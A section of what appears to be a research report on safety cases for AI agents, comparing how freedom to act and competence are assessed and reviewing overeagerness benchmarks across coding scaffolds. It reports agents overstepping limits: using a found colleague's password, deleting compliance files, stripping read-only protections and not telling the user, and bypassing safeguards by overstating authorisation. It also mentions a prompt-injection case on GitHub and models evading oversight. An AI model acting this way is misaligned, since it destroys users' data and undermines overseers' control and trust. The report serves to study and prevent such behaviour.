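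Say the archiving agent guesses the purpose of six undocumented tables. It gets four right, with confidence of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong, with confidence of 70% and 50%. Pairing each correct guess with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The agent was more confident about the correct guess in seven of them, so its discrimination is 7/8, or about 0.88.

Suppose the scaffold makes the agent ask whenever its confidence is below 75%. It asks about three tables, including both that it got wrong. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 55%, the agent asks about only one table and acts on a wrong guess about another. The discrimination is still 7/8, so the developer has changed the agent's initiative without changing its judgement, as those who favour separate treatment say is possible.

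(Good calibration would not be enough here. An agent that reported 67% confidence in all six guesses would be almost perfectly calibrated, since it was right about four out of six, but no cut-off would pick out the two mistakes.)

The example favours the separators because a program outside the model reads the confidence figure and applies the cut-off. In many agents, the model itself decides whether to ask. There may then be no figure to adjust, and training the model to ask more often could also change its guesses. A cut-off also can't catch a mistake the agent makes with complete confidence, unless it requires the agent to ask about everything. If the list of records needed for the lawsuit looks exactly like an old backup, an agent that seems competent may have no doubt that would prompt it to ask.

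Developers can change how often an agent asks questions without changing its competence, but the agent needs some competence to recognize when a question matters. A claim that the agent asks *when it matters* therefore needs evidence about both its competence and how often it asks. Of the three arguments for joint treatment, this is the strongest objection to judging the two separately, though it applies only to how that approach treats initiative.

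### Reach beyond the permissions

A list of permissions records what people intended an agent to be able to do. If a more capable agent can get past a limit that stops a weaker one, it has more freedom to act under the same permissions, and an auditor who reads only the permissions will miss the difference.

Google DeepMind (2025) tied this worry to particular levels of ability when it warned of "undirected action" by models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google's 2026 framework has a lower threshold for a model that is good at discovering details of its own setting and evading basic oversight. The model reaches it when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically reassesses the risk, including from the model's use inside the company.

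The same problem appears in a scheme designed to keep the properties of agents separate. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. *Goal complexity* is how hard a goal the agent can pursue, for example whether it can break the goal into parts and balance them. *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well. They rated four systems on scales from 0 to 5.

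| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. A single score for how agentic each system is would have hidden this difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would also choose safeguards separately for each property, matching the strength of supervision to autonomy and the safety precautions to efficacy.

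Efficacy, however, depends partly on skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from how much control the agent has over outcomes and how consequential its environment is. A constrained agent in a simulated world rates 1, and an agent with comprehensive control of something physical rates 5. The archiving agent fits this scale awkwardly. In their middle kind of environment, people carry out what the agent proposes, but this agent changes the live database itself, and nothing physical moves. A list of permissions isn't enough to work out how much control an agent has over outcomes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that better reasoning may raise autonomy and goal complexity together, because the agent gets past obstacles that would otherwise have made it return to a person. They also mention researchers' concern that highly capable agents could escape confinement, and they oppose full autonomy unless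 people have contained an agent's effects, limited its capabilities and ensured its alignment.

One reply from those who would judge the two separately is that this argument concerns the wrong ability. An agent gets round limits through capability, but the ability at issue in a safety case is competence in unfamiliar situations. An agent might be very good at getting round restrictions and poor at judging what a table is for. The argument therefore ties freedom to act to capability, and leaves open whether freedom to act and competence belong together.

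The other answer is that testers can find out what a limit can restrain. Google's own assessments may draw on tests of whether the model can get around its safeguards. The claim about freedom to act would then be "this model, in this scaffold, cannot delete undocumented tables".

That is the right way to write the claim, but it makes freedom to act less independent of competence than advocates of separate treatment wanted. When a company installs a better model under its old settings, the agent's actual freedom to act stays the same only if the limits never depended on the old model's weakness. Evidence about the limits therefore goes out of date when the model changes, and the company should test them again even if no permissions have changed.

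### A principle for some and a habit for others

Joint treatment can mean judging risk from both properties together or measuring both with one number. Morris and colleagues defend joint judgement as a principle and keep their two scales apart. So does the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal for regulation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It bases its risk tiers on a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of capability) and intelligence (competence at tasks). It also recognises that AI systems have these in different proportions, so a regulator would still need to assess each property. Safin and Balta also favour joint judgement, arguing that an agent should be able to affect less when fewer people can correct it.

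Other work combines the two measurements in practice. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) assigns systems to levels by requiring minimum scores on several properties. To reach level 1, a language-model agent needs an autonomy score of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks and must succeed at least 60% of the time with three or more tools under mildly changed conditions. Level 0 is for fixed automation, which scores at least 0.95 for autonomy on scripted work but fails as soon as conditions drift slightly. A level 0 system can therefore have a higher autonomy score than a level 1 system. Anyone choosing safeguards would learn more from the separate scores than from the level.

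The habit is most common in benchmarks. Feng and colleagues complain that these focus narrowly on how accurately an agent completes tasks alone, which probably encourages developers to keep automating. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* makes a related point about time horizons, which measure how long a task an agent can manage. They show how much a system can accomplish once somebody has told it to act on its own, but not how readily it would act without being told.

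Lassiter and Bent extend the criticism to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing their autonomy scale as an example of an evaluation that relies on capability benchmarks. The criticism is only partly fair. The scale's levels do describe what a system "can" do, from a single automated task up to every task without oversight, so a system may rate low because it is unable to continue or because its owner won't let it. But several levels also specify when a person must stay involved, which no test of task completion measures. Lassiter and Bent's remedy, taken from Feng and colleagues, is to measure how much involvement an agent asks for.

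The case for judging freedom to act and competence in unfamiliar situations together is considerably stronger than the case for merging them into one score. An administrator who measures them separately and then judges them together can see which one to change if the result is unacceptable, whereas a merged score shows only that something is wrong.

### What the arguments predict

If the freedom an agent should have depends on its ability, an extra permission should do little harm when the agent copes well with unfamiliar situations and a lot when it copes badly. There should then be some accidents in which the operator intended the permissions and the agent had passed its tests, but nobody had checked that the tests covered what the permissions allowed. If most accidents instead come from one plain fault, such as access that nobody meant to grant, separate reviews of freedom and competence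 would have caught them.

If models hold back mainly when they notice they are unsure, those with better judgement should overstep their authority less often. Changing only the scaffold's rules about when to ask should have a modest effect, since the model's ability to notice doubt stays the same. People who favour judging the two separately would expect the same model to ask much more or less often in a different scaffold, even though its judgement is equally good.

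If capable agents extend their own freedom to act, stronger models should cause more of the outcomes that permissions were meant to prevent than weaker models with the same permissions. If limits enforced outside the model hold equally well against weak and strong models, an auditor can treat the permission settings as evidence of how freely an agent can act, at least for the models tested.

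## The case for starting from hazards in the whole system

Many safety engineers would start by listing the harms that could occur in a particular setting, rather than with an agent's freedom to act or its competence. They would then work out how each harm could come about, and only after that decide what has to be true of the agent. They call a potential source of harm a *hazard*. The company with the archiving agent would start with the loss of records it must keep. It could list that loss even if nobody had foreseen the undocumented table. This is an advantage because there are far fewer kinds of loss than ways they can happen.

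### From a loss to a rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change them and send email. The user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent reveals this to colleagues when it emails them about moving a meeting.

They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk industries that looks for dangerous interactions between parts as well as failures of individual parts. The analyst identifies the people affected and what each of them values, then states each value as a loss to avoid. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, and the other attendees value timely news, so late notice is also a loss. The analyst then works out which behaviour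 could cause each loss and writes requirements for the losses that matter enough.

Here, emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change. Doshi and colleagues make both requirements precise enough for a program outside the model to enforce. The program would block some sequences of actions, require others, let safe ones through, and refer doubtful ones to the user. They checked a formal model of this arrangement with software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. That result depends on every piece of data having the right privacy label, so someone or something has to judge what is private.

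The second requirement concerns harm from *not* acting. Anyone who began by asking whether the agent acts too freely could easily overlook it.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds but did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. Mylius recommends supplementing those thresholds with STPA because it can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

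### The BIG argument

The fullest version of the hazard-first view is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The approach starts with an ethical argument that the system's benefits, remaining risks and constraints on human autonomy are distributed fairly among the people affected.

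The next argument covers the whole system, including the people and organisation around the AI. Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Engineers support this by arguing that the system stays safe both within its defined operating context and outside it. They identify hazardous scenarios and write requirements and operating limits to control them. They then divide these into more detailed requirements, until some apply to the AI model itself. Training data and test scores come in only at that point. Where a step is open to doubt, the engineers add a "confidence argument", for example to explain why anyone should believe the list of hazards is complete.

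One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. The two hazards are that the emergency services might miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. Because of the first hazard, the engineers require the system to locate a fire within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its starting, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. Because of the second, they require false alerts to be no more frequent than the current service's average of 52 a month. Engineers who started from the model could have measured its accuracy, but they would not have known how accurate it needed to be.

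A second example shows a hazard changing how researchers trained a model. The system recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and a sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made changes that large in 3% of the same cases. The researchers gave the model information about relative changes in dose and added a penalty to its training,

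λ · max(|Δ| − 0.75, 0),

where Δ is the change in dose and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with any excess. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

Both systems only alert or advise, so their designers had settled how freely they could act before the model was analysed. The archiving agent deletes things itself. Under the BIG argument, limits on its deletions would belong with the system's other controls, such as monitoring and human oversight, while its handling of strange tables would come partly under the claim about safety outside the operating context. The safety case would therefore still address freedom to act and competence in unfamiliar situations in different places, although the analysis didn't start from that distinction.

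Habli and colleagues also make an exception for general-purpose models, where the analysis of some behaviours starts with the agent. Behaviours such as hiding capabilities during tests or undermining oversight are worrying in any setting. Habli and colleagues want developers to show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and to assess the safety risk once they know the setting.

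### What hazard analysts object to in other safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise most existing work on safety cases for advanced AI, including the schemes of Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues. They object that it mostly justifies releasing a finished model on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step.

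They would have a developer first try to eliminate each hazard, then make it less likely or less severe, and finally record the remaining risk for a named "risk owner" to accept or reduce further. In Britain the usual standard is that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, so the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For the company with the archiving agent, the first step might remove much of the risk. If "deleting" a table only moved it to a holding area that a person emptied once a year, after checking with the lawyers, the agent could not destroy anything by itself, even if it acted rashly or misunderstood the situation.

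Feakins and colleagues find it hard to follow their own method, however. They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, but the two in their sample argument are an ability and a disposition: a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. An analyst assessing a general-purpose model without a particular setting may have little else to list.

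### Safe systems from unsafe agents

If engineers design the surroundings well enough, the agent may not need to be very reliable. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, take this idea from the study of human error. An organization using the *person approach* looks for a fault in the individual and responds with training or discipline. One using the *system approach* accepts that people will make mistakes and changes their surroundings so that fewer mistakes do harm. Bellay, Balint and colleagues regard retraining a model as equivalent to the person approach, and want more attention paid to the connections between an agent and everything around it.

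Bellay and colleagues match twelve familiar causes of human error with causes in agents. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to an agent having more material than it can process and so losing track of a safety instruction. (Their list includes "lack of assertiveness", which they use for output that isn't relevant enough to whatever receives it, and for losing sight of earlier instructions. Neither fits this report's definition of assertiveness.) An agent may also have a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. Someone has to fix that label, because better judgement would hardly help, and neither would limiting the agent to tools with harmless names. Bellay and colleagues offer no experiments, so their proposals, such as using a second agent to spot harmless-looking steps that add up to something dangerous, remain ideas to test.

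*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a carer tells a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. Before the robot moves, one layer can check its plan against the instructions and rules. A second can discover that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, but only after getting information about the building. A third has to hold the robot back when a resident steps into the corridor.

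If the three layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three work is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. Three layers that each work 95% of the time therefore guarantee only an 85% chance that all of them work together. Bensalem and colleagues can calculate the exact probability if they know how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked. They admit that nobody can yet estimate these quantities well for language-model agents, and that a developer who replaces the model has to estimate them again.

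The claim that three layers are necessary is partly true by definition, since they would count a single component that made all three checks as containing three stages. Their third layer, which deals with collisions and force, is also of little use in a database. The point about timing does apply to the archiving agent, because a reviewer who approves its plan in the morning can't have considered a table it finds in the afternoon.

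In the scheme proposed by Bensalem and colleagues, the second layer first determines whether the robot may act at all under current conditions. It then sets an "autonomy envelope", which specifies the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the robot may run before a checkpoint. A badly lit corridor may be acceptable, for example, but only at a lower speed. The scheme therefore specifies freedom to act separately, even though it starts from the safety of the whole system.

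### What driving standards keep apart

Car makers have for years separated freedom to act from competence in unfamiliar situations. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation by how a person and a car divide the work of driving. At levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole driving task while it is in use. A device that only warns the driver falls outside the scheme because it neither drives nor changes the driver's role.

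The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, for which the maker designed a feature. The edition that SAE shares with ISO, the international standards body, covers it in a separate chapter from the levels. A self-driving shuttle on one campus and a self-driving taxi that crosses a city can both be level 4, though their domains are very different. Neither the level nor the domain shows how well the vehicle drives.

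Another standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a function is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. The designers may have specified the wrong behaviour, or the system may not perform well enough. A camera in working order might still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Similarly, the archiving agent could destroy the mystery table with every part working as its makers intended.

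ISO deals with known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses, and its draft called unknown hazardous scenarios "Area 3". Engineers can write a test for a known scenario, but they have to search for unknown ones, for example by driving for long periods in varied conditions, and argue that any they have not found are acceptably rare.

Car makers therefore record who drives and where separately from how well the car copes, including in situations that nobody has listed. Who drives and where correspond roughly to latitude, and how well the car copes to competence under uncertainty. The records affect one another. For example, ISO's contents list includes handing over authority among the measures for improving safety, but a car can hand over because of fog only if it detects the fog.

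### Does the engineer still need two claims?

The company can trace the loss of records needed for the lawsuit back through several causes.

| How the records could be lost | What could prevent it | What the safety case must show about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyers never told the database team about the lawsuit | A procedure for marking protected records | Nothing |
| Nobody could restore a deleted table | Backups that the company has tested | Nothing |
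| The agent found a password and used it | Keeping passwords out of its reach | That it cannot get round its limits |
| The agent misread a table it had the right to delete | Blocking the deletion, or relying on the agent's judgement | Its latitude in the first case, its competence and initiative in the second |

The first two rows are the best argument for starting with hazards. A safety case that considered only the agent's freedom and competence would probably omit them, even though either might be the easiest place to prevent the loss.

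The causes in the other two rows involve the agent, so the safety case must still choose between separate and joint claims for them, because a block and the agent's own judgement need different evidence. Hazard analysis postpones that choice, but it shows how strong the claims must be. Suppose the agent encounters ten tables a year that the company still needs, and wrongly deletes 5% of them. The company then loses one every two years on average. If it can restore 98% of deleted tables, it permanently loses about one a century. Backups could therefore make an otherwise unacceptable agent acceptable, unless its mistakes tend to go unnoticed until the backups have expired.

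But hazard analysis can't supply every claim about competence, because engineers can derive requirements only from causes somebody has thought of. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment to support more rigorous claims that the safety requirements are complete. They still expect some uncertainty to remain, and want engineers to keep revising the argument. A claim about how the agent copes with unfamiliar situations partly covers causes the analysis missed, which is a good reason to keep it separate.

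### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

*The Safety of Autonomy*, also from York, defends the general approach by arguing that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems, though engineers must add to their methods. That seems right for the archiving agent, which has one job in one database. The approach is harder to apply to an assistant with a web browser, an email account and the ability to run any command. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do almost anything.

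Unknown situations on the road also mostly arise by chance, but an agent may meet text that somebody wrote to mislead it. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to copy private files into a public place. Long trials without an accident are weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

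Stopping is not always the safe choice for an agent. A car in trouble can often slow down and pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two systems may leave errors in both.

The largest difference is that an AI agent can take the initiative to expand its own access. A self-driving car may stray outside its domain, but it does not try to take control of another vehicle when it breaks down. An agent that finds a colleague's password can use it to gain access that its operators never included in the domain. The driving standards are therefore a good model for recording latitude and competence, but they have no ready place for evidence about whether an agent will stay within its limits.

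## Does the same model act more freely in a different scaffold?

The argument for treating initiative separately from competence depends on the assumption that the same model can act cautiously in one scaffold and freely in another. One way to check this is to give a model the same tasks in several scaffolds, as Qu and colleagues did with four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. They ran six models on 500 scenarios, for a total of about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, ran in all four scaffolds, while the other three ran only in their own developer's product.

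### How the scenarios work

Each scenario has a harmless request, a folder of files and some *traps*, which are particular actions that the user has not authorised. A run counts as overeager if it sets off at least one trap. In symbols, the definition of an overeager action *a* given earlier is

*a* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*a*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*a*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅),

where *A* is the set of authorised actions, *W*(*a*) is what the action changes, *R*(*a*) is what it reads, and *S* is the set of sensitive places. If the archiving agent only read the column names of the undocumented table, *W* would be empty, and the action would count only if somebody had marked the table as sensitive. Deleting the table would count unless the request covered it.

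In one scenario, a user asks the agent to install a service on a test server. A log of old commands in the folder contains a database password. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, searched the log, used the password and installed the service. The run set off two traps, but a benchmark that scored only completion would have recorded a success.

The researchers began with 101 scenarios written by experts, covering 24 kinds of overreach, such as deleting too much during a clean-up or weakening a security check. A program then varied the wording of each request, the arrangement of the files, the number of distracting files, the traps, and how explicitly the text set limits. The researchers checked every candidate against three scripted behaviours. In a clean-up scenario, for example, a cautious script deletes only temporary files and sets off no trap. A moderate script also deletes an old database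 file, which sets off one trap, and an overeager script deletes two whole folders and sets off both. The researchers kept a scenario only if each bolder script set off every trap the previous one did, and the boldest set off more than the most cautious.

This check is meant to remove scenarios that don't distinguish careful agents from careless ones. It removed none of the 505 candidates; the only five dropped were duplicates. The experts may have written good scenarios, or the check may be easy to pass.

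The researchers recorded the agents' commands and file edits, compared the folder before and after each run, and applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had triggered a trap. Two people re-examined 50 runs. They confirmed 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. The false alarms all involved one kind of scenario, about files that can change between a check and their use. In a repeat with Claude Code and GLM-4.6, 11 of the 62 overeager runs came from that kind of scenario. Even if all 11 were false alarms, the overeager rate would fall only from about 12% to 10%.

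### One model in four scaffolds

The table gives the share of overeager runs for each of the three shared models and the share of tasks completed in each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

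Qu and colleagues call the first three scaffolds permissive and describe OpenHands as one that asks before continuing. The shared models were overeager in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs in the permissive scaffolds, and in 0.2 to 4.5% in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6 alone went from 1.1% to 27.7%. (The higher figure needs some caution, because no whole number of runs out of 500 gives 27.7%, although the paper lists 500 for that pairing. The other two models also overreached far less in OpenHands, so the pattern does not depend on it.)

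The choice of model mattered too. Sonnet 4.6 was the most overeager of the three models in Claude Code, where it was overeager 15.9 percentage points more often than MiniMax-M2.7. But it was the least overeager in Codex CLI, and in Gemini CLI the differences between the three models were small enough to be due to chance. A developer therefore can't rank these models by how overeager they are without specifying the scaffold.

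The scaffold changed the agent's rate of overstepping by a factor of three or more, but its task completion rate by only a few percentage points. OpenHands completed the largest share of tasks, so it did not avoid overstepping by doing less. This is fairly good evidence for making separate claims about freedom to act and competence.

The evidence is much less clear about which part of the scaffold made the difference. The researchers credit OpenHands's practice of asking before it continues, but they had switched off confirmation prompts in every product they described configuring, including OpenHands, so approval prompts cannot explain the gap. This suggests that the scaffolds differed more in how readily the agent acted than in what it was allowed to do. But scaffolds also differ in their default instructions, their tools, how they return results to the model and their rules for stopping.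 OpenHands also had ten minutes for each run while the others had five, and the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. Finding the cause would require changing these things one at a time.

Clean-up tasks are also an exception to the low average for OpenHands. The paper's breakdown by kind of overreach implies that GLM-4.6 went too far in 10 of 25 clean-up scenarios in OpenHands, but in only 2 of 25 in Claude Code. In one scenario, the agent in OpenHands deleted a folder that held an old database file needed for legal compliance, along with a note that it should not be deleted. These samples are small, but the company with the archiving agent is worried about exactly this action, so a rate for clean-up tasks is more useful to it than a rate for overreach in general.

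### A second study with the opposite ranking

Several of the same researchers later ran a larger study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenHands did worst. They made 10,000 runs with the same four scaffolds and five models. They thought a fixed set of scenarios would be too easy for some agents and too hard for others, so they had a program choose scenarios as it went along.

The program chose from 120 combinations, each pairing a kind of overreach with a way of expressing the user's consent. For each combination, it kept a probability distribution, Beta(α, β), over how often a run would set off a trap. Both parameters started at 1. A run that set off a trap added 1 to α, and any other run added 1 to β. So a combination that had set off traps in three of four runs had the distribution Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 67%. Before each round, the program drew a random value from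 every distribution and ran the combinations with the highest values, after making sure each kind of overreach got at least 15 runs. It also added pressure to the scenarios, such as claims of urgency or tempting files.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2 | GLM-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19.6% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 16.8% | 5.4% | 14.6% |
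| Codex CLI | 11.2% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 25.8% | 6.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 11.0% | 6.8% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 42.8% | 33.0% | 57.2% | 25.2% | 22.6% | 36.2% |

Overall, 19.5% of runs counted as overeager. The researchers attributed 56.1% of the variation between the 20 pairs to the scaffold, 20.8% to the model, and 23.1% to particular combinations of the two.

Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands went from 1.1% in the first study to 42.8% in this one. The scaffold was almost the same version, and the main difference was the test. The added pressure may account for some of the rise. The program's choice of scenarios probably accounts for little of it, because the rate of traps did not increase as the search went on.

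The most likely explanation is a new counting rule. SNARE also counted a run as overeager if it left any new file in the folder or removed an existing one. The researchers acknowledge that this includes changes the user would have accepted. For example, one scenario asks for a script to move a database to a new format, and writing the script adds a file. Agents triggered the traps in only about 2 to 6% of runs on average, so the file rule must have produced most of the 19.5%. A scaffold that habitually leaves working files behind would score badly under this rule even if its agent never did anything a user would mind.

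SNARE's main finding about scaffolds depends heavily on OpenHands. Without it, the other three scaffolds average between 11.2% and 16.1%, while the five models average between 5.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 20.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On those figures, the model matters more than the scaffold, so SNARE is weak evidence that the scaffold usually has the bigger influence.

There is better evidence that initiative depends on the combination of model and scaffold. GLM-5 was overeager in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 23% in Codex CLI. MiniMax-M2's rate moved in the opposite direction, from 23.2% to 14%. Neither comparison includes OpenHands. Both studies found that the ranking of models changed between scaffolds. If a safety case used a model's results in a different scaffold as evidence about initiative, its conclusion would be a guess.

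### Different models in one scaffold

If the scaffold alone determined how freely an agent acts, different models in the same scaffold would overreach about equally often and in similar ways. Lim and Neo gave the same scaffold instructions to Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each partway through. A fourth model, the auditor, then played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands, while steering the session towards one of three situations. The 100 sessions, three models and three situations gave 900 audits. Another copy of the auditor model judged only what the agent did after the cut.

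Beginning with a real session is meant to make the test hard to recognise. A judge compared transcripts with other real sessions and picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios the auditor invented from scratch 29% of the time. In five of the 900 audits, the agent wrote that something might be artificial.

| Situation | Overreach that the judge looked for | Share of audits | Model with the highest share |
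|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own credential fails and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's | 1–6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The user only asks questions | Editing, creating or deleting files | 6–31% | Kimi K3 |
| The file to be edited is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87–94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |

The situation made more difference than the model. On a general overeagerness scale from 1 to 10, each model's average varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its best and worst situations, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within any one situation. About seven in ten audits scored 1. Each model was the most overeager in a different situation, so a company would learn little about its archiving agent from an average over situations the agent will never face.

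These results have some limits. Lim and Neo imitated Claude Code's instructions rather than running the real product. All the sessions had originally involved Claude models, so each model was continuing work that another had begun. In some credential audits the agent never found the colleague's credential, so the 1 to 6% may understate how often an agent would use one it had found. The judge for the question-only audits also flagged edits to comments and notes, which a human checker didn't count as overreach.

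Developers have found overeagerness in their own models, too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test much like Lim and Neo's, in which two models continued coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff from the same point. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Since both continued the same sessions, the difference comes from the models. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low and suspects that greater persistence partly caused the difference.

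One of its examples is close to the archiving agent's problem. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files, some of which may have held unsaved work. The permission to delete, the wrong choice of machines and the failure to check all contributed to the damage, so we can't tell from this example alone whether initiative or competence was to blame.

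Later models seem to have improved, though not in every respect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 got round a safeguard or a faulty permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Moonshot, quoted by Lim and Neo, describes "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3 and suspects that training on long tasks caused it.

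Anthropic's 0.01% is not comparable with the 27.7% in Qu and colleagues' first study, because Anthropic's figure covers everything its staff did with the model, most of which offered no temptation, while the benchmark consists of temptations. Still, these reports all describe differences between models or effects of training, and a change of scaffold produced none of them.

### Writing the limits down

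A test can make an agent look better than it is if the prompt states the agent's exact limits. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph setting out what the user consented to, and kept everything else the same.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the consent paragraph | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
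| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6 had no overeager runs with the paragraph in place, but 13 out of 76 without it. The agent only has to follow a written rule when the paragraph is there, and otherwise has to use the files and the request to work out what the user would want. Someone who tested GLM-4.6 only with the paragraph would have concluded that it never overreached.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and they describe the result as an upper bound. In the full set of 500, where other features also varied, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of the scenarios that stated no limit and 11.8% of those that stated one explicitly, a difference that chance could easily explain. MiniMax-M2.7, tested without the paragraph on a second version of the 76 scenarios, overreached 6.6% of the time instead of 21.1%. Wording can clearly matter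 a great deal, but a developer shouldn't count on a written limit to remove most overreach.

Lim and Neo found a larger effect with the read-only file. An agent might reasonably take the lock for a fault, and in nearly all the runs the agent did. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra discovered a second, stronger protection on the file, removed that too, and never told the user. The researchers then repeated the same 100 sessions after adding a line to the project's instructions saying that nobody may edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any session. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of the 100 sessions, and in one of them it called the rule a "hard constraint" in its reasoning, then looked for a way around it.

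This comparison helps separate initiative from competence, which is hard to do from a single run. If a model stops overreaching once someone writes the limit down, it had probably failed to infer the limit. If it restates the rule correctly and still breaks it, poor understanding is not the explanation. A company could test the archiving agent the same way, by running its trials with and without an explicit rule against deleting undocumented tables. If the rule stops the overreach, better instructions are the likely remedy; otherwise the company needs a block outside the model, or a different model.

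Standing instructions are part of the scaffold, so they may also explain some of the differences between products. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach can be more pronounced when the standing instructions stress persistence. It had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious so that they wouldn't overwrite users' work, and it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Developers can also write their own policy on which actions need the user's confirmation, and OpenAI trains its models to follow it. Editing a few sentences, which is about the smallest possible change to a scaffold, can thus make the same model more or less ready to act.

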